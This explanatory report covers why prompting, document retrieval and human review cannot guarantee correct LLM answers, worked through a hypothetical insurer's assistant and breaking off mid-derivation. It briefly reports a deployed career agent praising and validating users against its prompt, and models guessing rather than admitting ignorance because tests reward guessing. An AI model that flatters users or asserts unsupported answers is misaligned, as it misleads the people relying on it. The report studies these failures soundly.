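# Limits of prompting, document retrieval and human review as safeguards for language-model applications

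## The three safeguards and what a guarantee would require

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce words that are likely to follow a given passage. With further training, it usually responds to a question with an answer. The answer reads fluently whether or not it is true. A fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination.

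Many organisations build such models into their own products, including staff help desks, customer-service assistants and tools that summarise documents. Most use the model as the supplier delivers it, so they try to keep its answers correct by working on its input and output. Developers write instructions for the model, which is known as prompting, and add a search step that finds relevant documents and includes them in the input. People then check the output.

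The three safeguards are often used together. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents (programs in which a model carries out several steps of a task) and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Fourteen of the 20 teams used an off-the-shelf model without further training, and nine had elaborate retrieval pipelines. Of the survey respondents, 79 percent wrote their prompts by hand, some with a model's help, and 74 percent relied on people to verify outputs. Only 31 respondents answered the verification question, and the researchers recruited largely through events and their professional networks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

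### How an application is put together

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. For an input x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_N, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

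p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_N | x, y₁ … y_N₋₁)

No term in this product measures whether the text is true. Training on accurate text makes true continuations more likely, often much more likely, but a false sentence with familiar phrasing can still score higher than a true one with unusual phrasing. Sampling also means that the same question can get different answers. Developers can lower the temperature setting until the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that identical prompts may yield slightly different outputs because of hardware arithmetic and the way servers group requests. One good answer in a test is therefore weak evidence that the next run will also produce a good one.

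The context is all the text the model has for one answer: instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state without being given a document. It is named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An application developer works almost entirely on the context.

The first part of prompting is the system prompt, text that the developer places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, gives typical instructions: the model may admit that it lacks information, should extract exact quotations before answering, and must use only the supplied documents. Just over half of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed had prompts under 500 tokens, while a few had prompts over 10,000. Instructions of any length enter the model as text and change the probabilities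 of what comes next. No separate program enforces them unless the developer adds one.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches for relevant passages and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. In a common form, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages of similar meaning. It converts each question the same way, scores every passage by the inner product of the two lists, and adds the top few to the prompt. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes this standard form as retrieving once and then generating. If the first search goes badly, nothing in the pipeline corrects it. In the newer agentic form, the model issues the search itself, reads the results and may search again with a better query. This corrects some bad searches, but an early mistake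 can now carry through several later steps.

The third safeguard is human review. Some organisations have an employee read each answer before anyone acts on it, and others check only a sample. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a second model score its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-confidence responses and a random share of the rest. Any such arrangement has a review coverage, which is the share of all outputs that a reviewer examines, and a detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs among those examined that the reviewer catches. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends human review wherever possible and adds that the reviewer needs access to the material that would verify the output, such as the original notes behind a summary.

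### One question at an insurer

A hypothetical insurer has an assistant that answers 10,000 staff questions a week using the company's policy documents. The design is ordinary, though the traffic is heavy. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a real assistant of the same kind, which retrieves from policy manuals and internal wikis, uses a task-specific prompt and includes in-text citations. In a one-month pilot, that assistant served 55 employees and handled about 4,000 queries, roughly a tenth of the hypothetical insurer's monthly load.

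A claims handler asks whether a customer's home policy, which began in March 2026, covers water damage from a pipe that burst after the house had stood empty for 45 days. The 2026 edition of the policy excludes such damage once a home has been empty for more than 30 days in a row, so the correct answer is no. The 2024 edition, which still applies to some long-standing customers, has a 60-day limit.

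The application joins the handler's question to the system prompt, in which the insurer's developers tell the assistant to answer only from the supplied passages, name the edition and clause, and say so when the passages do not settle the matter. The search step then scores the whole document store against the question and returns five passages. These may include the 2026 clause, and probably include the 2024 clause too, since the two differ by a single number and their embeddings are nearly the same. The model uses the prompt, question and passages to generate an answer token by token, stating that there is no cover because of the 30-day limit in clause 14 of the 2026 edition. The insurer's reviewers examine part of the week's output, including this answer. A reviewer checks it against clause 14 and the policy's start date, and approves it.

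All three safeguards worked here, but each could have failed. The model could have followed the 2024 clause, the search could have missed the 2026 clause, and the reviewer could have checked the clause but not the date.

### Correct, grounded, compliant, approved

People who run these systems often use "accurate" for four different properties. An answer is correct if it matches the facts, which for the insurer means the policy that applies to this customer. It is grounded if the supplied or cited passages support it. It is compliant if it follows the developer's instructions. It is approved if a reviewer accepted it. An answer can have some of these properties and lack others, as four possible replies to the claims handler show.

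| Reply and what happened to it | Correct | Grounded | Compliant | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover, citing the 30-day limit in clause 14 of the 2026 edition; the reviewer accepts it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covered, citing the 60-day limit in clause 14 of the 2024 edition, which the search returned; the reviewer finds the clause and accepts it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No cover, because of a 30-day limit; the search had returned only a guide to claim forms, and no reviewer sees the reply | Yes | No | No | No |
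| No cover, with the right passage in the context but no edition or clause named; the reviewer sends it back | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The second reply is the worst for the insurer because it passes every check except the one that matters to the customer. The third happens to be right because 30-day limits are common in the model's training text. If the policy had set a less common limit, the same tendency would have produced a fabrication, a specific claim that nothing in the supplied documents supports.

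Researchers who build tests now tend to score correctness and grounding separately, often calling the latter faithfulness. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) explains that a model can recite a true fact that it did not take from the documents, or it can be "faithful but wrong, misreading a passage it genuinely used". The second example is a little loose, because a misread passage does not support the claim drawn from it. An answer is more clearly faithful but wrong when it accurately reports a passage that is itself wrong or does not apply. *Orbit AI* (2026) gives another clearer case, in which a system abstains, or declines to answer, by truthfully reporting that evidence is missing although the question had an answer. The abstention misleads nobody but leaves the claims handler without an answer.

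The gap between being supported by evidence and being correct can be large. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 1,680 questions about simulated retail records to ten models. A separate model, without seeing the correct answers, judged whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim. Of the 16,800 answers, 42.0 percent were correct and supported, 24.7 percent were supported but wrong, 0.9 percent were correct but unsupported, and 32.4 percent were neither. A grounding check alone would have passed 11,202 answers, 37 percent of them wrong. The questions were hard by design, and many needed facts from several databases in sequence, so the share at an insurer would probably differ. But the result does show that a grounding check errs mainly by passing wrong answers, not by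 rejecting correct ones. When the researchers gave their own system the right evidence for every step, it answered 97 to 99 percent of the questions correctly, which suggests that most of the supported but wrong answers rested on incomplete or irrelevant evidence.

User approval does not establish that an answer is correct, either. Beauchemin and Khoury (2026), in *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, gave 154 students and employees of a Quebec university an assistant that explained car insurance contracts. Users rated 82 percent of its 3,759 answers positively and under 3 percent negatively. Yet the more knowledgeable participants reported that it had invented an exclusion in the province's standard form, drawn on a rare contract that did not apply, and given two contradictory answers to one question. The study did not measure how many of the well-rated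 answers were wrong, and ordinary users with a like button are not trained reviewers. Still, people who ask because they do not know the answer will have trouble judging it, and the insurer's claims handlers are in that position every day.

### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee here means either an assurance that no wrong answer will occur or a proven upper limit on the error rate under stated conditions. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) defines hallucination risk as the probability that a model's output contains a hallucination for an input drawn at random from a given distribution. The same definition works for the insurer with "wrong answer" in place of "hallucination". Let H(x) be 1 if the assistant answers question x wrongly and 0 otherwise. The risk R is the average of H(x) over the questions that staff actually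 ask. The strict guarantee is R = 0, and the weaker one is R ≤ ε for some stated ε, usually with a stated confidence.

The weaker kind of guarantee is possible for a fixed system. Suppose the insurer draws 1,000 questions at random from a normal week, has experts grade the answers, and finds 20 wrong, a measured rate of 2 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an upper limit on the true rate. With confidence 1 − δ, the true rate is at most the measured rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of questions graded. For 95 percent confidence the added term is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, so the limit is 5.9 percent. At that limit, the system would give about 590 wrong answers in an average week, compared with 200 at the measured rate. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes lowers the limit to about 2.9 percent.

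The limit is guaranteed only under three conditions. The test questions must be drawn at random from the same stream as the real ones, the graders must be right, and the model, prompt and documents must stay the same. The last condition tends to lapse unnoticed because, as Commey observes, suppliers update models frequently, sometimes without explicit version numbers. A new edition of the home policy would also void the limit. The limit concerns an average, so it guarantees nothing about the reply a particular claims handler receives.

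Gumaan cites a theoretical argument against a strict guarantee, which holds that no computable model can match every possible computable source of truth, so some failures are unavoidable across an open-ended range of questions. The argument applies less strongly to a narrow system that is allowed to decline to answer. But a system that always declined would make no errors and be useless, so a meaningful guarantee must also specify what share of answerable questions the system answers. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* accounts for this by scoring both correct refusals on unanswerable questions and false refusals on answerable ones.

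A claim that errors fell is weaker than either form of guarantee. It compares two systems on the same questions. For example, the insurer's system might get 8 percent wrong before retrieval is added and 2 percent after. That would spare staff 600 wrong answers a week and could easily justify the expense, but it would not put an upper limit on the error rate for next month's questions.

### What the safeguards achieve, and where retrieval came from

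Each of the three safeguards reduces errors. Anthropic tells developers that prompts allowing a model to express uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information", though its guide gives no figures. In tests of two small models, Commey found that stricter instructions about output format improved structured data extraction, while some general-purpose additions to the prompt made citation worse. A human reviewer who catches some wrong answers and does not spoil right ones reduces the number of wrong answers that reach staff.

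For retrieval the evidence goes back to the origin of the method. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, wanted to repair two weaknesses of models that rely on parametric knowledge, namely that nobody can easily update what they know and that they hallucinate. The researchers joined a search over 21 million Wikipedia passages to a text generator, small by present standards, and trained the two together. In one version the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the top passages z:

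p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Each passage therefore counted in proportion to its search score, whether or not it was the right one. Applications today mostly skip the joint training and paste the passages into the prompt of an already trained model.

Retrieval did improve accuracy. On a standard set of search-engine questions, the system matched the reference answer 44.5 percent of the time, against 36.6 percent for the best model without retrieval in the comparison. Evaluators also compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues and found the retrieval system more factual in 42.7 percent of pairs, the plain generator more factual in 7.1 percent, and both factual in 17 percent. About a third of the pairs received none of these verdicts. The system also answered 11.8 percent of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, an early measurement of correct but ungrounded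 output. Lewis and colleagues claimed only a reduction in hallucination, writing that their models "hallucinate less".

Some later marketing made stronger claims. By 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, sellers of legal research tools were advertising retrieval products that "avoid" hallucinations or give "hallucination-free" citations. Model suppliers have been more careful when advising developers. OpenAI writes that prompt engineering "reduces the chance" of undesired content, and Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* warns that its recommended measures may be insufficient in some scenarios. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* said that its techniques "don't eliminate them entirely" and that developers should always validate critical information.

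## Why written instructions are not reliably followed

The insurer's assistant broke its developers' instructions in two of its four replies to the claims handler. One reply had no supporting passage, and the other named no clause. Both are ordinary failures, even with clear instructions and a capable model.

### An instruction is more text

An added instruction only changes the probabilities of the words that follow it. The change is often large, because suppliers train their models on many examples of instructions and fitting answers. Suppose the assistant names the clause in 60 percent of its answers without the instruction and in 98 percent with it. At 10,000 answers a week, 200 still do not name the clause, and these go out with the rest unless the developers add a program that checks for a clause number.

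Suppliers also train models to give the developer's text priority over the user's. This makes the system prompt harder to override, but this training too works by changing probabilities. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found that they contradict one another about what system prompts can control. Some researchers report that explicit statements of values reduce unsafe output, while others report that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety directives. The review is mainly about policy, since a US executive order and an EU code of practice both treat system prompts as something to govern. Its warning that controlling the text does not guarantee control over the model's behaviour also applies to developers.

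### Why a model guesses when told not to

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading freely downloadable model at the time, for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Three attempts are too few to establish a rate, but the paper offers a general explanation of such errors, with one part for each stage of a model's training.

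In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. The result is a base model, which has had no training in answering questions. Kalai and colleagues link its errors to a task that looks easier, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Let V be the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. The generation error rate, err, is the probability that the base model outputs a member of E. The same model can serve as a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Test this classifier on an even mixture of true statements, drawn from the training distribution, and false ones, drawn uniformly from E. If m is the share it gets wrong, then

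err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by scaling those probabilities up or down.

The proof covers two kinds of classifier error. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects true statements that make up a share r of the training distribution, a well-calibrated model also places about r of its own output on statements with probability 1/|E| or less. The true statements among these have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that output is false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of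 the test.

Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them, and only one of 365 dates is correct for each person. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The insurer's policy limits are similar, since nothing about home insurance implies 30 days rather than 45.

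Kalai and colleagues state that the bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A system that has a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the system is badly calibrated, with a large δ. Training after the first stage can make a model less calibrated in the same way, so a model that can abstain need not hallucinate.

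Trained models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined are graded this way. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests also train them to guess, and an instruction to admit ignorance has to work against that training. The argument is plausible but theoretical, because Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much of the guessing comes from test scores.

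They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, the same model expects to lose a full point, and it should abstain.

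This proposal is for people who build tests and train models. An application developer could paste the same sentence into a system prompt, but nobody at the insurer deducts points from the assistant. The sentence would help only if training had taught the model to act on such thresholds, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models do.

### The arithmetic of many rules

Most prompts contain more than one rule. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test of instructions for agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 separate requirements. If a model follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all N rules with probability p^N.

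| Chance of keeping each rule | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 40 | All of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

If the insurer's assistant had 20 rules and a 99 percent chance of following each, it would break at least one in about 1,800 of its 10,000 weekly answers. If it had 80 rules, it could break each one no more than about once in 1,560 answers for 95 percent of its answers to follow them all. A developer who tests one new rule at a time and sees it followed 99 times in 100 would have no reason to expect so many answers to break a rule.

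In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 216 writing tasks, to which they added between one and ten mutually compatible rules that a program can check, such as a length limit, a required keyword or a banned punctuation mark. All ten models did worse as the number of rules grew. In one comparison, 57.4 percent of answers kept all of five rules and 21.3 percent kept all of ten. If each rule had remained as likely to be kept, compounding alone would have given 0.574 squared, or 33 percent, at ten rules, so the chance of keeping each rule had also fallen.

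The same comparison showed that automated checks can overstate compliance. Developers often ask a second model, called a judge, whether an answer follows the rules. Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, and it passed 81.5 percent of the answers with five rules and 65.7 percent with ten. A developer relying on this judge would have believed that about two-thirds of the ten-rule answers were compliant, when only about a fifth were.

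IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, gave models up to 500 rules, each requiring a given word to appear in a business report. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best of 20 models followed only 68 percent of the rules when given 500, and that most errors at high rule counts were omissions. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of rules and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily or fell steeply from the start.

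### Ten rules to 160

The most thorough recent test is the first experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026). Five models each wrote short essays with 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules to follow. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (a markdown list, plain text, prose and a table) and put them either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for every combination of rule count, format and placement, 960 in total, and a program checked every rule.

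| Share of essays that kept every rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

With 80 rules, four essays out of 800 kept every rule, and with more than 80, none of 1,600 did. No format or placement of the rules prevented this. The greater number of chances to break a rule cannot explain the decline, because if Claude Sonnet 5 had kept each rule as reliably as it did with ten, 60 percent of its essays would have kept all 80. The rules that Eliav added were also easier on average than the five fixed ones, which should have slowed the decline.

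The insurer should not expect a literal zero in practice. In the test, every rule applied to every essay, and fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is hard in itself. In a staff assistant, far fewer rules apply to any one answer. A rule about refunds, for example, is irrelevant to a question about burst pipes. But prompts from real applications are hard for other reasons, since their rules are longer and more varied. Kutomanov notes that in *AGENTIF*, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30 percent of the instructions.

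Some of the decline comes simply from having more instructions to follow. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, meaningless text and a list of rules that each replaced one word with another and could not interfere with each other. The model made at least 95 percent of the replacements correctly only up to about 37 rules, or about 18 when the replacements were densest.

Stronger models follow written instructions more reliably, but they still often fail on harder tasks. Among the five models in Eliav's test, which did not include the suppliers' strongest, the best followed all ten rules 35 percentage points more often than the weakest. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five rules about style and structure to programming tasks and tested 31 models. The best model followed all five in 46.75 percent of tasks on one set of problems and 40.95 percent on another.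 Adding the rules also made the code worse on average, although none of them concerned what the code had to do.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on office tasks across simulated services such as email and calendars. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall success rate, 70.0 percent, against 52.4 percent for the best freely downloadable model. On the tasks with extra instructions about how to act or report, 30.6 percent of failed attempts achieved the right result but broke an instruction. Annotators designed these tasks to make a strong model fail, so the rates overstate the trouble in routine work. Still, even the most compliant model broke about 10 percent of the instructions about which procedures to follow. Judging whether a model followed its instructions has improved more clearly than following them. A majority vote of three judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro,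 each made against written criteria, agreed with human reviewers on every instruction check that Yang and colleagues audited.

### Rules that conflict

The power formula assumes that following one rule does not affect the chance of following another. Suppose the insurer's developers add the rule "always give the claims handler a clear yes or no". When the passages do not settle the matter, the assistant cannot follow both this rule and the rule to say that the passages do not settle it, so the chance of following both is zero, however reliably the model follows each rule alone.

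Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for conflicts among 22 checkable rules. For each of the 231 pairs, they measured how often a model followed both rules and compared this with the rate expected if the rules did not affect each other, which is the product of the rates for each rule alone. Fifteen pairs were impossible to satisfy by design, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Of the other 216, about 12 percent failed significantly more often than expected. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed a rule to write exactly five bullet points and a rule to include a section of assumptions when given each alone. When given both rules, it never followed both, although they were compatible. Some other pairs were followed together more often than expected.

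One early choice can also break several rules at once. Given eight rules, GPT-5-mini followed the one telling it to reply in JSON, a strict data format. This broke four other rules, about headings, a summary line, a title and lowercase letters, and the software raised no error.

Anand and Chattaraj also combined rules at random, up to 20 at a time. As the number of rules rose from one to 20, the share of individual rules followed fell from about 96 percent to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 percent for GPT-5-mini. Some random combinations are impossible to satisfy, which accounts for part of the drop. But GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models and the largest drop, so conflicts between rules cannot explain all of it.

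A developer can try to fix the prompt by rewriting it. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of rules once, grouping similar rules, merging overlapping ones and stating which should win in a conflict. Across lists of 8 to 20 rules, this raised the share of rules followed by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the change was −1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of the rules in 20-rule lists. The study compared the rewrites with raw lists rather than competently written prompts, so careful developers may gain less. If two rules cannot both be followed, someone has to drop one, because rewording cannot reconcile them.

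*AGENTIF* recommends splitting a long instruction into several shorter ones. Zhong and colleagues tested something similar by asking for the code first and then giving the rules one at a time. The models followed more rules this way than when they received them all at once, but they also broke more working code. On everyday programming tasks with five rules, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 9.3 percent of its original value, compared with 5.8 percent when all the rules were given at once.

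Another option is to correct the answer after the model has written it. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) had a model rewrite each answer five times and a judge pick the version that seemed to keep the most rules. The share of rules kept rose by up to 7 points with two rules and up to 4 points with ten. With ten rules, the best model improved from 66 to 70 percent. The same model reached 75 percent when a program picked the version instead. The judge was right only 73 percent of the time, and its errors lost about half of the possible gain. These were older models, and a better judge should recover some of the difference. The method requires several extra model calls per answer, and in a few cases the rewritten answer no longer addressed the question.

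### Rules that nobody can count

All of these tests use rules with a definite check, or at least written criteria, but prompts also contain rules about manner, such as being friendly, balanced or careful. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) compared a deployed agent's behaviour with its system prompt on both kinds of rule. The agent, built on GPT-4o, talked people through their career plans over four days in a randomised trial. The researchers coded all 17,930 turns of conversation, including 9,317 by the agent. Two people coded a sample, and models that had matched their coding labelled the rest.

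The trial ran twice with different prompts. In the second, larger run, the agent mostly followed the rules that were easy to check. It stayed within a two-sentence limit in 72 percent of its replies and carried out the scripted ending in 98 percent of sessions. The prompt also told it not to be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything the user said, but it praised or reassured people in 51.7 percent of its turns, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. It was told to ask gently challenging questions but did so in only 1.2 percent of turns. The rate was 1.1 percent in the first run, where the prompt had not asked for any challenge.

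The agent did not reliably follow countable rules either. The first prompt told it to ask one question at a time, yet about 40 percent of its turns contained several. Compliance with the length limit fell from 82 percent early in a session to 62 percent after the fifteenth turn. The audit covers one older model and two prompts, and the human coders agreed least on what counted as a challenge. Praise fell from 84 percent of turns in the first run to 52 percent in the second, which may be partly due to a firmer instruction, although the participants also changed.

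The two kinds of rule differ in how easily people notice a breach. A five-sentence reply is visibly too long, but a reply that praises a weak plan just looks friendly, and the lack of challenge becomes apparent only when someone counts such replies across many conversations.

"Be accurate" is a rule of the second kind. If the assistant wrongly tells the claims handler that the limit is 60 days, the sentence looks the same as it would if it were true. The instruction also doesn't supply the missing fact. To obey it, the model would have to tell valid statements from invalid ones, and in Kalai and colleagues' bound, errors come from the model's limited ability to do this. The instruction may make the model more cautious, which is useful, but the developers cannot tell from the answers whether it is working.

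Nepal and colleagues advise developers to replace such rules with ones they can check. The insurer could require the assistant to quote the clause word for word, name the edition and state the date the customer's policy began. They promise only that somebody will notice when a model breaks such a rule, not that it will follow the rule more often. Even if the assistant followed every rule, its answers could still be wrong, as the reply based on the 2024 edition showed.

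### New wording or a new model

A prompt that does well in tests may do so partly because of its exact wording. Kutomanov describes a study by Dong and colleagues that gave models several close variants of each task, some reworded and some with a distracting addition. A model got credit for a task only if it handled every variant. Scores fell by up to 61.8 percent of their original value, and GPT-5, the most robust model, lost 18.3 percent. Part of the drop is expected because a model has more chances to fail when it must handle every variant.

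Chance variation makes the effect of a new wording hard to see. When Yang and colleagues repeated the same task with the same model and software, the outcome differed in 21.7 percent of comparisons. A developer who changes one sentence and sees a bad answer turn good may be seeing only this variation. New wording can also make results worse, as some general-purpose additions did for citation in Commey's tests.

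Suppliers sometimes replace the model while the prompt stays the same. The closest evidence on the effect of this comes from tests that gave different models identical rules. In Eliav's experiment at 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules kept by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. At 80 rules, Gemini Flash did 10.7 points worse with prose and 15.0 points worse with a table than with plain text, while the other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text results. A developer who chose a table because it worked well with one of those four could see considerably fewer rules followed after switching to Gemini Flash.

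Models also differ in which rules they break. In *MultiVerse*, GPT-6 Astra was best at following instructions about when to ask for clarification, Gemini 3.8 Flash at following instructions about the order of steps, and GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model, at following instructions about procedure. A new model could therefore follow more of the insurer's rules overall but start leaving out the edition of the policy. An average compliance score would not show this, so the developers would have to check each rule separately, on the same questions, before and after changing models.

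## When the search step misses the needed passage

A model that follows every rule in its prompt still cannot quote a clause that the search step never returned. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system like those that companies run and asked it 3,108 questions about subjects such as finance, law and medicine. They then traced 377 of its wrong answers by hand to the earliest step that had failed. In 284 cases, or 75 percent, that step came before the model began writing its answer. Counting only the earliest failure gives more weight to the early steps, because some of those answers might have been wrong even after a perfect search. The researchers had also not tuned the system to its documents.

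### Where a passage gets lost

The software first cuts each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long. A boundary can separate a rule from its exception. In the insurer's 2026 policy, one chunk might end with the promise to cover water damage from burst pipes, and the next might begin "This does not apply once the home has been empty for more than 30 days in a row". A search for burst pipes finds the first chunk but may miss the second, which mentions neither pipes nor water. The retrieved chunk then supports the wrong answer. Leung and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The best passage explained that "the country" faces the Pacific, where 60 percent of the world's typhoons form. The search ranked it too low because it did not name the Philippines.

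Larger chunks keep more exceptions together with their rules, but they also mix topics, which makes each chunk a weaker match for any one question. Many developers let neighbouring chunks overlap a little. A long definition or table can still be split across chunks, as Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIT-RAGBench*, a test of how models use retrieved text.

Next, a model called an encoder converts each chunk into an embedding, a single vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. That vector has to represent everything in the chunk, so it captures details poorly, including the one number that distinguishes the insurer's 2024 clause from its 2026 clause. Leung and colleagues recommend filtering by stored labels such as source or section, and the insurer could filter by edition. The filter works only if somebody labelled the editions correctly and the software has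 the start date of the customer's policy.

A small model often rewrites the user's question as a search query, and it can drop a detail such as the 45 days. The software then ranks the chunks by their similarity to this query, but similar text may not contain the answer. When Leung and colleagues asked for the year of a company's governance report, their system retrieved many chunks from the right report but none that gave its year, and the model answered with years mentioned in the text.

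The software then keeps only the top k chunks, perhaps five. Suppose the claims handler asks which of twelve home policy editions exclude damage in empty homes, and each edition's rule is in a separate chunk. Even with perfect ranking, the five chunks can cover at most five of the twelve editions.

Many systems first retrieve a longer list of chunks, then reorder it with a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each chunk. This is more accurate than comparing vectors but too slow to run on the whole document store. The reranker cannot recover a chunk that the first search missed, and it can drop one that the search found. Leung and colleagues asked a system which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The search found both prison terms, but the reranker placed one below the cut-off, and the model named the wrong defendant.

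Some of these failures are easy to fix. When the researchers split documents at sentence ends and passed more chunks to the model, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 82.8 percent. Their automatic classifier attributed 246 errors to the steps before the model, down from 560, and 288 to the model itself, up from 272. These counts are rough because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible step only 58 percent of the time.

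### What a miss costs

Let r be the chance that the search returns the needed passage, a the accuracy with that passage and b the accuracy without it. Then

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

With r = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, accuracy is 0.855 + 0.02, or 87.5 percent. The model therefore fails to answer 1,250 of the insurer's 10,000 weekly questions correctly. The search found the needed passage for 450 of these questions and missed it for the other 800. Although the search misses only one time in ten, almost two-thirds of the failures follow a miss. Accuracy would rise to 95 percent if the search never missed, compared with 92 percent if the model never misread a passage.

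Suppose a question needs three passages and the search finds each with probability 0.9. If the misses are independent, it finds all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and accuracy falls to 74.7 percent. To find all three 90 percent of the time, it would have to find each one 96.5 percent of the time. Misses are rarely independent, however. The search tends to find passages from the same document together, which raises the chance of getting all three, but passages about different things compete for the same k places, which lowers it. When asked about the financing of two companies, Leung and colleagues' system filled its top places with chunks about only one of them.

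The formula treats a as fixed, but retrieving more passages to raise r can lower a, because models also make mistakes when the right passage is in a crowded prompt. The formula also counts an abstention as a failure. The 800 failures after a miss could all be wrong answers, or they could all be statements that the documents do not settle the matter, and the difference is large for the insurer.

### Which passages one query can bring back together

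Embedding-based search can also miss passages when a question needs several of them, because a single query vector has to score them all above every other passage. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions in the vectors limits which sets of documents a search can return.

Take n documents, each with a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and require a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score in the wanted set and the highest score outside it. If some query must be able to retrieve every possible set of k documents with that gap, then

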